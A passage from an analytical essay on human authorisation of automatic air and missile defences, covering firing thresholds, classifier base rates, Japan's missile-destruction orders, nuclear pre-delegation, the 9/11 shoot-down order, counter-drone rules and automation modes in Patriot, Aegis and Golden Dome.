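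Testing also has limits. Engineers tested the first version on land and then, in 1997, aboard the USS Ashland. The ship had a full crew, so they used only subsonic targets. They later used supersonic ones against an unmanned test ship. Tests cannot directly confirm an error rate of less than one per system lifetime. A year of testing without an error shows, with 95% confidence, only that errors are on average more than about four months apart. Engineers have to infer the longer interval from more common errors, such as false tracks, and from a model of how those errors combine.

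### How sure the system has to be

Every firing rule implies an answer to the question of how likely an object must be to be hostile before the system fires. Let p be that probability, Lf the loss from hitting a friendly or civilian object, and Lh the loss from letting a hostile one through. Firing carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × Lf, because the object may be harmless. Holding fire carries an expected loss of p × Lh. Firing is the better choice when

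p × Lh > (1 − p) × Lf

which rearranges to

p > Lf / (Lf + Lh).

If hitting a harmless object is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through, the system should fire only when p, the probability that the object is hostile, is above 0.9. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

Failing to fire at an attacker and firing at a harmless object put different people at risk. Suppose that a hit on the ship would kill 37 sailors, as on the Stark, and that the unknown object might be an airliner with 150 people aboard. If the planner counts only lives, and counts them equally, the system should fire when the probability that the object is hostile exceeds 150/187, or about 0.80. If each sailor counts double, this threshold falls to about 0.67. If foreign passengers count for nothing, it falls to zero and the system should fire at everything. An engineer who enters a cut-off of 0.9 has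 therefore made a judgement about whose lives to risk, even if it looked like a technical choice.

If a shot stops a hostile missile only half the time, firing prevents only half of Lh, and the formula's threshold for equal losses rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A second layer of defence also raises the threshold, because holding fire is less dangerous when a gun may still stop the hostile missile later. The tolerances above fit this pattern. They are ten times stricter for the defensive missile than for the gun, although this may also be because a stray missile can do more damage further away.

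Any rule for firing on doubtful tracks implies a ratio between the lives of passengers and the lives of sailors, because the system will fire on some of those tracks and not on others. Some people will object to weighing these lives against each other at all. Their objection has force, but the rule will imply a ratio even if planners refuse to choose one. If planners write the ratio down, others can at least disagree with it.

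### The mix of traffic

To use the threshold, the system or its designers need a value for p, which depends on more than sensor quality. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts tracks into hostile and harmless, flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 tracks.

| | Half are hostile | One in a hundred is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 5,000 | 100 |
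| Hostile tracks flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Flags that are right | 99% | 49% |

Both columns use the same classifier. In the first, a flag easily clears the 0.9 threshold. In the second, it does not clear even the 0.5 threshold, because 1% of the harmless tracks outnumber the hostile ones. With a 1% false-alarm rate, at least about 9% of tracks have to be hostile for a flag to reach 0.9. If only 1% are hostile, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1%.

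Planners can make the mix more favourable by choosing where a weapon operates. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of the Cold War that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Almost anything that sounded like a submarine would therefore have been an enemy, so the recognition software could be fairly simple.

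A ship near a busy air route has no such advantage, and its mix of traffic can change quickly. If a government closes its airspace during a war, most of the remaining fast tracks may be hostile. When airliners return, the same settings produce many more wrong flags. Intelligence analysts may miss this because their job is to study the enemy, and how often a flag is wrong depends just as much on how many harmless aircraft are flying. Such mistakes happen in practice. In 2003, Patriot's classification criteria were too broad for the aircraft around it.

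This weakens the separation between planning and release. If the classifier above flags two identical tracks and the threshold is 0.9, the system should fire where planners assumed that half the traffic was hostile, and hold fire where they assumed one in a hundred. The track and the permission to use force are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption. If a person checks the target before the system fires, a mistaken assumption can do only limited damage, because someone like Woodward may still doubt a track that meets all the criteria. Without that check, the assumption about traffic becomes part of the release decision.

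Planning assumptions only partly determine when the system fires, because the officer who turns on automatic mode can look at the sky that day and may know that airliners have returned. But this helps only if the officer knows what mix of aircraft the settings assume and can change them. A choice between "Normal" and "Sensitive" doesn't show the officer what mix is assumed.

### Whether political leaders own the assumptions

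Political leaders approve the rules, so they are arguably also responsible for the assumptions in them. Military practice partly supports this view. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, the approach that NATO and many Western forces claim to follow. Leaders state their intent, set the risk threshold and define the outcome, and subordinates work out the rest. Nobody expects a defence secretary to choose a radar setting. On this view, leaders make the decision that matters when they set the acceptable risk.

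Leaders may approve a rule without setting any risk threshold. The standing rules of engagement reach the Secretary of Defense, but people far lower in the chain of command choose the 500 knots, the two missiles and the word "Unknown", and some of them enter these at sea. Reports back up the chain may come too late to help. *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)*, another set of Navy teaching notes, says that captains used to be told to keep superiors informed as they proceeded and are now told to inform them of the results.

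The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which drew on 49 specialists in military, technical, legal and political fields, sets a stricter test. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to decide in time, and to act in a way that affects its use. This standard is demanding, as expected from a project that set out to strengthen human agency. But the first part is hard to dispute here, because a minister who has never heard that the settings assume an empty sky cannot foresee what will happen in a crowded one.

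Ministers can understand some assumptions, such as a map of the area, an end date, the location of civilian air routes and the difference between "free" and "tight". They can also decide, for example, how sure the system must be before it fires on something that might be an airliner, and be told how many wrong shots the staff expect at that level. They cannot realistically review track-quality scores, radar filters or every statement that a captain changes during a deployment. The main obstacle is interpretation rather than secrecy. A defence secretary could ask for the value of x, but the number would mean little unless somebody explained which errors it leaves out.

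The reply succeeds for assumptions that staffs present to leaders in a form they can question, but fails for most others. Signing the rules makes a leader answerable for delegating the work, but it does not show that the leader judged the mix of traffic or the ratio of losses. In many cases nobody has judged the ratio, because each office chose one setting and no one worked out what the settings imply together.

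### Learned classifiers

Machine learning makes these assumptions harder to find. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), engineers can trace the if-then code in Aegis and Patriot from input to output, but the behaviour of trained models is hard to predict in conditions unlike those of their training. A trained classifier may have no 500-knot threshold for an officer to question. Its assumptions are spread through the choice of training examples, the labels people gave them, the penalty for each kind of error during training and the cut-off applied to its output.

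The assumption about traffic is especially easy to miss. Engineers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples, because a classifier trained on few hostile examples learns little about them. Suppose the classifier in the table was trained this way and reports 99% confidence when it flags a track. On a route where one track in a hundred is hostile, that flag is right only 49% of the time. An officer who has set the threshold at 0.9 sees 0.99 on the screen and has no reason to doubt the flag.

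Engineers can correct the figure with simple arithmetic if they know the real mix, but somebody has to estimate that mix and keep the estimate up to date. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. For a classifier, that ought to include stating the share of hostile tracks in the training data and the share the designers expect in use, in words a captain can compare with the traffic on the radar.

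Hand-written rules are not necessarily safer than learned classifiers. Work points out that, according to one analysis, mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. He expects AI to identify targets better in some settings, including air defence. If a learned classifier cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, its flags on the quiet route would be right about 91% of the time instead of 49%. Testers can also measure a classifier's error rates on recorded tracks, whereas a captain who enters a speed limit may never learn how many airliners would have met it. But recorded tracks include only aircraft and missiles that someone has already encountered, in whatever proportions they were recorded.

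## How political leaders authorise force in advance

Ministers seldom know what speed threshold a ship's computer applies, but they can decide in advance who may fire, at what, and until when. They do this through statutes, dated orders, secret letters and standing rules. The table compares five such permissions. Two entries for NATO are missing because it does not publish its rules.

| Permission | Who grants it | Who receives it | Trigger | How long it lasts | How it ends | Who hears afterwards |
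|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, order with approval | Defence minister, with the prime minister's approval | Military units | A missile may be coming | Until the danger passes | Minister lifts it, with the prime minister's approval | Parliament, if units act |
| Japan, order in advance | Defence minister, under procedures the prime minister approved | Military units | A sudden launch, with no time for approval | A period the minister sets | It lapses | Parliament, if units act |
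| US nuclear pre-delegation, 1957 | President | Named senior commanders | Nuclear attack, with no time for the president to decide | Indefinitely | President withdraws it | President, once in contact |
| NATO missile defence | North Atlantic Council | NATO commanders | Unpublished | Indefinitely | Council changes the rules | Unpublished |
| US unit self-defence | Secretary of Defense | Every unit commander | Hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent | Indefinitely | Secretary changes the rules | Superior commanders |

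### Japan's two routes

*Japan's BMD* (2008), a Japanese Ministry of Defense briefing on missile defence, explains that until 2005 the country's military, the Self-Defense Forces, could legally shoot down an incoming ballistic missile only under a defence operations order. The prime minister issues this order when an armed attack has begun or is clearly imminent. According to the briefing, a missile with a range of up to 1,000 km reaches its target in roughly five to ten minutes.

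On 22 July 2005 Japan's parliament, the Diet, added an article to the Self-Defense Forces Act to fill the gap. It is now Article 82-3, and its full text appears in the Ministry of Defense's *防衛省設置法等の一部を改正する法律案参照条文*, a collection of statutes attached to a later bill.

Under the first paragraph, the defence minister may order units to destroy ballistic missiles that are heading for Japan. The minister may do this only if there is reason to fear that a missile will come, the order is necessary to protect people or property on Japanese territory, and the prime minister approves. Once the danger has passed, the minister must promptly lift the order, again with the prime minister's approval.

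The third paragraph covers emergencies that move too fast for the minister to get the prime minister's approval at the time. The minister draws up emergency procedures and the prime minister approves them. The minister can then order units in advance to destroy a missile without further approval from the prime minister, but must set how long the order lasts.

The two routes differ in what the prime minister approves. On the first, the prime minister approves the particular order, knowing whatever the government knows about the particular threat. On the second, the prime minister or a predecessor has approved only a set of procedures, perhaps years earlier. On either route, the minister can sign the order before the launch, and units may fire at a missile that did not exist when the minister signed.

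The ministry's briefing gives examples of when each route applies. The first applies when the government has intelligence that a launch towards Japan is likely within several days. The second applies when it has only partial intelligence about a possible launch, or when a satellite has gone out of control and may fall on Japan. The prime minister is therefore least directly involved in the order when the government knows least. This is awkward, but it is hard to see how a law meant to deal with surprises could avoid it.

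The Japan Times Weekly's *Defense chief given intercept role* (2005) reported that the law let the defence chief order interceptions without approval from the prime minister and the cabinet. The ministry's briefing lists the law's two aims as a prompt response and "strict civilian control". Both descriptions are defensible, because the defence chief is also a civilian politician and the prime minister did give some form of approval.

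Japan's parliament, the Diet, has less say over orders under Article 82-3 than over some other domestic uses of the military. When a prime minister sends out troops to keep public order on his or her own initiative, the government must seek the Diet's approval, normally within 20 days, and withdraw the troops if the Diet refuses. Article 82-3 does not provide for a vote. It requires the prime minister to report the result to the Diet promptly if units act, but does not require a report on an order under which nobody fires.

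Japan's law also does not require anyone to judge whether harm is intended, which is the hardest question in air defence. The trigger is where the object will land, which radar can estimate. The law covers ballistic missiles and any other object, apart from aircraft, whose fall would cause serious damage, including a friendly country's broken satellite. *自衛隊の行動に関する枠組み*, a chapter of the Ministry of Defense's annual white paper, places missile destruction among the tasks of keeping public order, separately from defence operations.

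### One order, from preparation to launch

In April 2023 North Korea announced that it had finished a military reconnaissance satellite and would soon launch it. On 22 April the Japanese defence minister, Yasukazu Hamada, ordered preparations, which Japan's Ministry of Defense summarised in *弾道ミサイル等に対する破壊措置の準備に関する自衛隊一般命令について* (2023). Commanders were to prepare to move Patriot batteries to Okinawa and to send out destroyers carrying SM-3, an interceptor that hits missiles above the atmosphere. The stated reason was that a destruction order might follow. Nobody had permission to fire yet, so planning was still separate from weapons release.

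On 29 May North Korea gave notice of a launch between 31 May and 11 June. Hamada issued the destruction order the same day, under the third paragraph. Japan's Ministry of Defense published the order's terms in *弾道ミサイル等に対する破壊措置の実施に関する自衛隊行動命令について* (2023). These terms and the outline of the emergency procedures in the ministry's briefing show who made each decision.

| Who | What they decided | When |
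|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | The emergency procedures: which objects count, which weapons to use, how to confirm a threat | Beforehand; the published outline dates from March 2007 |
| Defence minister | To issue the order, and its target, area, forces and end date | 29 May 2023 |
| Chief of the Joint Staff | The remaining details | After the order |
| Commander of Air Defense Command | How to direct the assigned units, and whether a missile meets the order's condition | During a launch |

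The minister limited the order to missiles that appeared to come from North Korea and that Japan's missile defence system had confirmed would fall on Japanese territory. Destroyers were to stay in the East China Sea, where they could protect Japan. The order assigned Patriot units to named bases on Okinawa, Miyako and Yonaguni, and to a site on Ishigaki still under discussion with local authorities. It would lapse on 11 June unless the minister decided otherwise.

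This gives the commander little political discretion. The commander's instruction is to destroy any missile that meets the condition, not to judge whether destroying it would be wise. Hamada settled the policy question on 29 May and left the commander to determine, on the day, whether a missile met the condition.

An order to destroy missiles "confirmed" to be falling on Japan relies on a predicted landing point, which always has a margin of error. If the margin straddles the coast, somebody has to set a cut-off, and neither the published terms nor the outline of the procedures gives one. Officers and engineers presumably chose it. A minister who signs the order is therefore authorising force above a certain probability without necessarily knowing what it is, much as a captain does when choosing "Sensitive" on an American ship.

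A case from October 2022 shows the commander's role. A North Korean missile crossed Aomori in northern Japan, climbing to about 1,000 km and flying about 4,600 km. Radar sites and destroyers tracked it, Air Defense Command combined their data and judged that it would not land on Japan, and nobody fired, according to Jiji Press's *日本領域落下恐れなら破壊措置 米国向けミサイルも撃墜可能* (2022).

That missile had the range to reach Guam, where the United States keeps bombers. Article 82-3 would not have covered shooting it down to protect Guam. Jiji Press explains that the government would first have had to find that the launch clearly endangered Japan's own security, and then act in collective self-defence. The permission needed to intercept a missile therefore depends on where it is expected to land. Japan was also about to receive a new SM-3 that was said to work above 1,000 km, which would let it hit more missiles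 without expanding what the order covers.

Japan's prime minister has a limited role during a missile launch. North Korea fired at least one ballistic missile at 5:59 a.m. on 12 August 2026, and it flew about 690 km before falling into the sea outside Japan's exclusive economic zone. Officials reported to the prime minister immediately, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026). The prime minister gave three instructions, none of which concerned whether to shoot: to gather information and inform the public, to check on aircraft and ships, and to prepare for the unexpected.

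### From dated orders to a standing one

Japanese governments first used these orders for launches that North Korea had announced. VOA reported that in March 2009 the defence minister ordered the interception of any dangerous debris from a planned rocket launch, after senior officials on the Security Council had approved the use of missile defences. In 2012 the government again chose an advance order, while saying that it did not normally expect anything to land on Japan and that people should carry on as usual (Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *北朝鮮による「人工衛星」と称するミサイル発射の発表に関する対応* (2012)). If units destroyed anything, the minister was to publish the result at once. ARY News' *Japan says will destroy NKorea missile if threat to territory* reported that the February 2016 order ran until 25 February, the end of the expected launch period.

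A temporary order to destroy incoming missiles suits an enemy who announces launches. On 3 August 2016, North Korea fired a medium-range missile from a mobile launcher. Japan saw no signs of the launch beforehand and had no destruction order in force. The warhead landed inside Japan's exclusive economic zone. If it had been heading for a city, Japan's forces would have had no order to intercept it. Government sources then told the Yomiuri newspaper that the order would become permanent (The Japan News' *Japan to make missile interception a standing order* (2016)). Within days, Agence France-Presse published a story headlined *Japan military on alert to destroy N. Korea missile* (2016), which DefenceTalk carried.

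Because the third paragraph requires the minister to set a period, a "permanent" order under it can only be a series of renewals. This keeps some political control, because a minister has to sign each renewal. But a minister signing the same order for the tenth time may well examine it less closely than Hamada did in May 2023.

After its launch on 31 May failed, North Korea promised another, possibly without notice. On 11 June, the day Hamada's order was to lapse, the ministry extended that order too, "for the time being", Arab News' *Japan extends order to destroy North Korea missile* (2023) reported. If the standing order of 2016 was still in force, the order of May 2023 may mainly have added particular places and forces. The published documents don't make clear how the two orders related.

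### Nuclear weapons without the president

Dwight Eisenhower delegated far more authority than any Japanese minister, also because he might not be available in time. In the mid-1950s American planners expected Soviet bombers, and US fighters were about to receive the Genie, an unguided rocket with a nuclear warhead for destroying bombers in flight. Eisenhower began with air defence, and in April 1956 he approved the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States without further approval from him. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation that included retaliation. Officials spent more than two years preparing the instructions, which senior commanders received in December 1959. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published many of the declassified papers.

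For retaliation, the central condition was that the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President". The authority was to last only until the commander could reach the president or a lawful successor. These written terms are narrow, but the commander who receives the authority also judges whether the condition holds, at a time when the telephone lines are down and bombs may already be falling. In Japan, by contrast, the minister decides that an emergency order is necessary, and the commander checks a landing point.

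John F. Kennedy inherited the arrangement from Eisenhower, and his staff disliked it. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

Narrowing the instructions took years. Records of a White House meeting in October 1968 show Lyndon Johnson's advisers telling him that, if the president were dead or missing, the existing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even after a small or accidental attack. Johnson approved a more limited version. The old instructions were based on the assumption that the two countries would fight as one, but by 1968 they were close to fighting each other. The instructions had no end date and had stayed in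 force after that assumption was out of date.

Still, a general with Eisenhower's letter in the safe could decide that the radar was wrong, or that retaliation could wait an hour.

### An alliance, and every ship's captain

NATO has to authorise missile defence on behalf of 32 governments, which cannot meet while a missile is in flight. In the Chicago Summit Declaration of May 2012, when the alliance had its first working capability, the leaders promised "full political control by Allies" over any military action. They said in the next sentence that, because flight times were short, the North Atlantic Council was agreeing "pre-arranged command and control rules and procedures". The two sentences are compatible only if political control means control over the rules, because the governments will have no control over individual interceptions.

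The declaration also required the rules to take account of the consequences of an interception, which include falling debris. Intercepting a missile aimed at one ally may drop debris on another, so somebody has to decide beforehand how much of that risk the second ally should accept for the first. This is a highly political decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether ministers made it explicitly or whether it followed from where ships and radars were placed. It is also difficult to change, because NATO decides by consensus and a government that regrets the rules cannot rewrite them alone.

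Unit self-defence is the broadest and most ordinary of the five permissions. Under the published part of the 2005 US standing rules of engagement, commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation to exercise unit self-defense". A hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent triggers this. Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, though "imminent" need not mean immediate or instantaneous. The rules contain no end date, map or list of enemies. This permission is an instruction within the American chain of command, separate from a state's right of self-defence in international law.

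The authority is deliberately broad because nobody can list in advance everything that might attack a ship. The Secretary of Defense gives it to the captain, relying on the captain to recognise hostile intent. A gun in automatic mode cannot recognise intent, so when a captain uses that mode in self-defence, the ship applies a rule about a target's speed instead of the rule about intent that the Secretary approved.

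The standing rules were written for a commander looking at a particular contact, so it seems a stretch to treat them as political approval for whatever the autonomous system's settings include. A defender of this practice can reply that the captain has still made the judgement, by concluding that any fast, low object closing on the ship in these waters this week shows hostile intent. That conclusion is reasonable in a war zone with closed airspace. Near an air route it is more of a guess, and the captain makes it before the object appears.

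### The order of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, the United States had air defences but no advance permission to use them against hijacked airliners. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for Congress and the president, found a prior understanding that only the president or the Secretary of Defense could order an airliner shot down.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93, the last of the four hijacked airliners, crashes in Pennsylvania |
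| 10:07 | The north-eastern air defence sector first hears that United 93 has been hijacked |
| About 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney, told that an aircraft is 80 miles from Washington, authorises fighters to engage it |
| About 10:18–10:20 | President George W. Bush confirms the order by telephone |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the air defence sector |
| 10:38 | Fighters take off from Andrews, outside Washington, under separate instructions |
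| 10:39 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the order has reached the pilots |

The aircraft that Cheney authorised fighters to engage had probably already crashed. The Secret Service was relaying reports to Cheney's White House shelter from the Federal Aviation Administration, which may have been watching the aircraft's projected path instead of its actual radar return. Cheney was also wrong at 10:39, because the sector's officers had received the order but had not passed it to the pilots over Washington and New York. The officers were not sure how the pilots should carry it out, and the pilots still had instructions to identify aircraft.

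The Andrews pilots had permission to fire, which reached them through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. For a while, two groups of American pilots protected the same city under different rules. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about the Andrews fighters.

Haste was only part of the problem. Even an instant decision by Bush at 10:07 would have come after the crash, and the officers at the sector would still have been unsure how to carry it out. Authorising force in advance gives commanders time to turn the permission into instructions and pilots time to practise them. The Bush administration soon adopted this approach. By 27 September, the New York Times reported, the president had authorised two Air Force generals to order a threatening airliner shot down if there was no time to reach him or other senior officials.

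### A permission that leaders may not give

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 included a similar permission. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use against human lives, if nothing else would avert the danger. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down on 15 February 2006.

The court's first reason was that the constitution, as the judges then read it, did not let the armed forces use military weapons in a domestic disaster. Its more important reason was that shooting down an airliner with innocent people aboard would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as objects by using their deaths to save others. The judges did not accept that the passengers were doomed anyway. They also noted that a minister would often have to act without knowing for certain what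 was happening on board.

The court rejected weighing some lives against others, as the previous section's formula does with 150 passengers and 37 sailors. But the German law would have let the minister kill passengers knowingly, whereas a planner who accepts a one-in-five chance that an unknown track is an airliner does not intend to hit one. The court did not rule on the risk of mistaken identity or on defence against a military attack from outside, so the judgment does not forbid automatic air defence. It does bar German leaders in peacetime from permitting anyone to knowingly shoot down an aircraft with passengers aboard, no matter how carefully they write the conditions or how senior the person who decides.

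The judges saw no such obstacle when an aircraft carries only the attackers or is empty. Japan's drafters avoided the problem by leaving aircraft out of Article 82-3.

In 2012 the court's two chambers jointly relaxed the first objection and allowed military weapons in catastrophic disasters. In 2013 the court held that when such a disaster affects more than one German state, the federal government must decide as a body, even in urgent cases, so the defence minister cannot act alone. Japan deals with the same shortage of time by letting one minister sign the order beforehand, whereas the German court would accept the delay to keep the decision with the whole cabinet.

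### Drones over Langley

In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, the base detected the drones but could not determine their purpose, and "no one held the authority to act". They cite no document for this claim. Both support the Golden Dome missile defence programme and work in the industry that would build it.

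It is probably a little too strong. The base commander could have acted in self-defence against an attacking drone. But a drone that hovers and perhaps takes photographs commits no obvious hostile act, and nobody could demonstrate hostile intent without knowing its purpose. The standing permission did not cover this situation, and whoever could have widened it did not do so in time.

Officials had seventeen nights to act in this case, while every other case in this section allowed only minutes or seconds. More time does not help if officials cannot agree which agency may act, or if they fear that a falling drone or a jammed signal might harm people nearby.

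In January 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force issued guidance that gave commanders of bases in the United States more authority to detect, assess and respond to drones, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo telling the department to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment. Under the memo, legal reviews of weapons should take ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. The department said the memo did not change the rules for using the equipment.

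In a corrected version of the guidance dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Even where the rules stay the same, this changes officials' incentives, because a refusal now leaves a record with the task force. In his September memo, Hegseth also told commanders to weigh the risk of using the equipment, but refusal, unlike approval, requires a signed explanation, which gives an official in a hurry a reason to approve. In the terms of the earlier formula, Hegseth has raised the perceived downside of holding back. That is understandable after Langley, though people who live under the flight path might want somebody to record the risk of using the equipment as carefully.

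Several European countries have changed their laws, or proposed to, for the same reason. On 23 September 2025 the Lithuanian parliament voted to let the army shoot down drones that violate the country's airspace, so soldiers do not have to judge a drone's intent first. Romania had passed a law that let its forces destroy drones in peacetime, but Reuters reported that the government had not yet approved the rules for applying the law when a Russian drone crossed the border in September 2025. In November 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to let the armed forces fire on dangerous drones when assisting the police. The dignity argument in the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft does not apply, because drones carry no passengers.

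### Narrow and broad permissions

A narrow permission keeps the choice with political leaders but may not cover the event that occurs. Japan's orders, which applied only for set dates, did not cover the launch of 3 August 2016, and the rules at Langley did not cover drones that only watched. A broad permission covers more events because it leaves more to whoever interprets it. That was a commander in the case of Eisenhower's letters, but for an automatic defence it is mostly the planners who wrote the settings.

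Leaders can, however, relax one limit on the use of force while keeping another. When Japan moved to a standing order, it extended the period of authorisation but, as far as anyone has reported, still allowed force only against a missile on course to land on Japan. Lithuania authorised force against a wider range of targets but did not change where it could be used. US self-defence rules do not fix the time, place or target in advance, and depend entirely on a commander's judgement of intent.

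For responses that no person can check, the best authorisation is probably one that lasts a long time and covers a narrowly defined target. Leaders can then answer the political question once, calmly, and leave as little as possible to be judged in seconds. The weakness of a long authorisation is that it can become outdated, as the instructions of 1968 showed, and renewal dates help only if somebody re-examines the assumptions before signing.

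Some commanders want authority to automate more as the danger grows. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and they want the answer written down before the first interceptor reaches orbit. They offer as a model Israel's civil-defence command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds, without a human decision, under rules that people wrote and rehearsed beforehand. However, a false interception can do more harm than a false warning, because it may bring something down on people instead of sending them to a shelter for a few minutes.

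How narrowly leaders can define a target depends on what else is in the sky. Few harmless objects behave like a ballistic missile descending on Japan, so a minister can describe the target in one sentence and be fairly confident of what the order covers. Drones are much harder to describe. In January 2024 an attack drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, arriving just as a friendly drone was returning. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, nobody fired an interceptor because of difficulty telling the two drones apart. Broader permission to fire would not have helped the crew distinguish them, and an automatic system that fired on anything resembling the attacker might have shot down the friendly drone.

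## Who switches a defence to automatic

When there is no time to approve each shot, the last person to authorise the use of force is often whoever changed the system's mode. Most automatic defences have some version of four settings, though armed forces name them differently.

| Setting | What the system does by itself | If nobody acts | Last human release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and tracks | No shot | The order to fire |
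| Approval required | Also ranks targets and recommends a shot | No shot | The approval |
| Fire unless stopped | Also fires | A shot | The change of mode, unless a supervisor steps in |
| Fully automatic | Also fires, and nobody can intervene | A shot | The change of mode |

The biggest change is from "approval required" to "fire unless stopped". If the operator is slow, absent or unsure, the system holds fire in the first mode but fires in the second. "Fire unless stopped" can become "fully automatic" without anyone changing the setting, if an incoming missile is too fast for the operator to veto the shot.

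### Patriot and the warships

The US Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system waits for an operator's approval, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years. An operator can override any automatic engagement decision, according to the US Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), and a crew can abort a missile in flight. A separate setting determines whether the computer or people identify aircraft.

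Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence of the 1970s against nuclear missiles. Once Safeguard's crew was authorised to engage, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, but not at the lower altitudes where Patriot operates among many aircraft. The Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991 they used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too quick and complicated for a person to control step by step. Hawley says that success made the Army complacent. By 2003 it was relying on a mode it had originally kept for emergencies.

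Patriot's automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", in Hawley's words, and gives an operator few points at which to influence what the system does. American warships allow finer control. Aegis can automate an engagement "from detection to kill", according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), but a crew need not automate everything at once. On the Ship Self-Defense System, each doctrine statement has its own sector and automation setting. A captain could, for example, let the ship fire automatically at fast objects from the north but require approval for those from the south, if airliners fly there.

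### Golden Dome's scale

Golden Dome would offer this choice for the defence of a whole country. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the task force preparing to operate it, as saying that commanders will be able to use "any sensor, best shooter, right C2" (command and control). A radar in one state could guide an interceptor in another, and somebody would have to decide how much of that happens without approval.

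On 11 August 2026, General Guetlein said he wanted the warfighter to select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. At an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September, he spoke of "100% human-in-the-loop" control in peacetime and said that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant quote both September remarks.

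The August version is more informative because it gives some idea of who would choose. "Warfighter" is the Pentagon's word for anyone in uniform who uses the equipment, from a four-star commander to a sergeant at a console. The term suggests that the choice would be made by someone in the military rather than a politician, but it does not specify a rank.

The next table compares what is publicly known about the three cases.

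| | Warship | Patriot | Golden Dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders automatic mode | Captain, or an officer the captain has empowered | Army commanders | "The warfighter" |
| What justifies it | Captain's judgement of the threat | Ballistic missiles expected | The threat "accelerates" |
| How long it lasts | Until someone turns the statement off | Until someone changes the order | Not public |
| How people reverse it | Turn the statement off, or put the gun on standby | Return to semi-automatic, or put launchers on standby | Not public |

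The programme justifies automation by the number of threats and sensors as well as by speed. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate, describes missiles that are faster, more manoeuvrable and more numerous than before, with decoys among them. In August Guetlein added that no staff could make sense of data from so many sensors, over so large an area, without artificial intelligence. The system has to combine the data, pick a weapon for each threat, fire it and check the result. According to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds. If he means that literally, a person would have no time to take part.

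Gopalaswamy and Dant accept this part of the argument. In a large attack, several orbiting interceptors could reach each of hundreds of missiles, and people cannot work out in seconds which interceptor should target which missile, which missiles to leave for later layers, and which apparent launches are debris.

Guetlein also told the Senate that the shield would "expand decision space". The system may take people out of the decision to fire interceptors, but if it stops the first missiles automatically, a president has longer to decide whether to retaliate, which matters much more than any single interception.

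The argument from numbers is weaker for the version of Golden Dome that the Pentagon plans to finish first. By 2028, it plans to connect mostly existing systems to defend against a small attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack on the country's leaders), according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* says that version could consist largely of the long-range interceptors already in Alaska, plus some Patriot and THAAD batteries. A rogue state would fire a few missiles, and operators might well have time to approve the shots while the warheads coast through space.

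A decapitation strike is harder to handle with a scale that moves with the threat, because an attacker who wants surprise will strike in what looks like peacetime, when every shot still needs approval. The targets also include the people with the most authority to order the switch to automatic. Washington can be defended against such a strike only if nearby batteries are already on automatic or someone outside the city has authority to switch them without asking. Guetlein has not said publicly which he intends.

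### Who moves the scale
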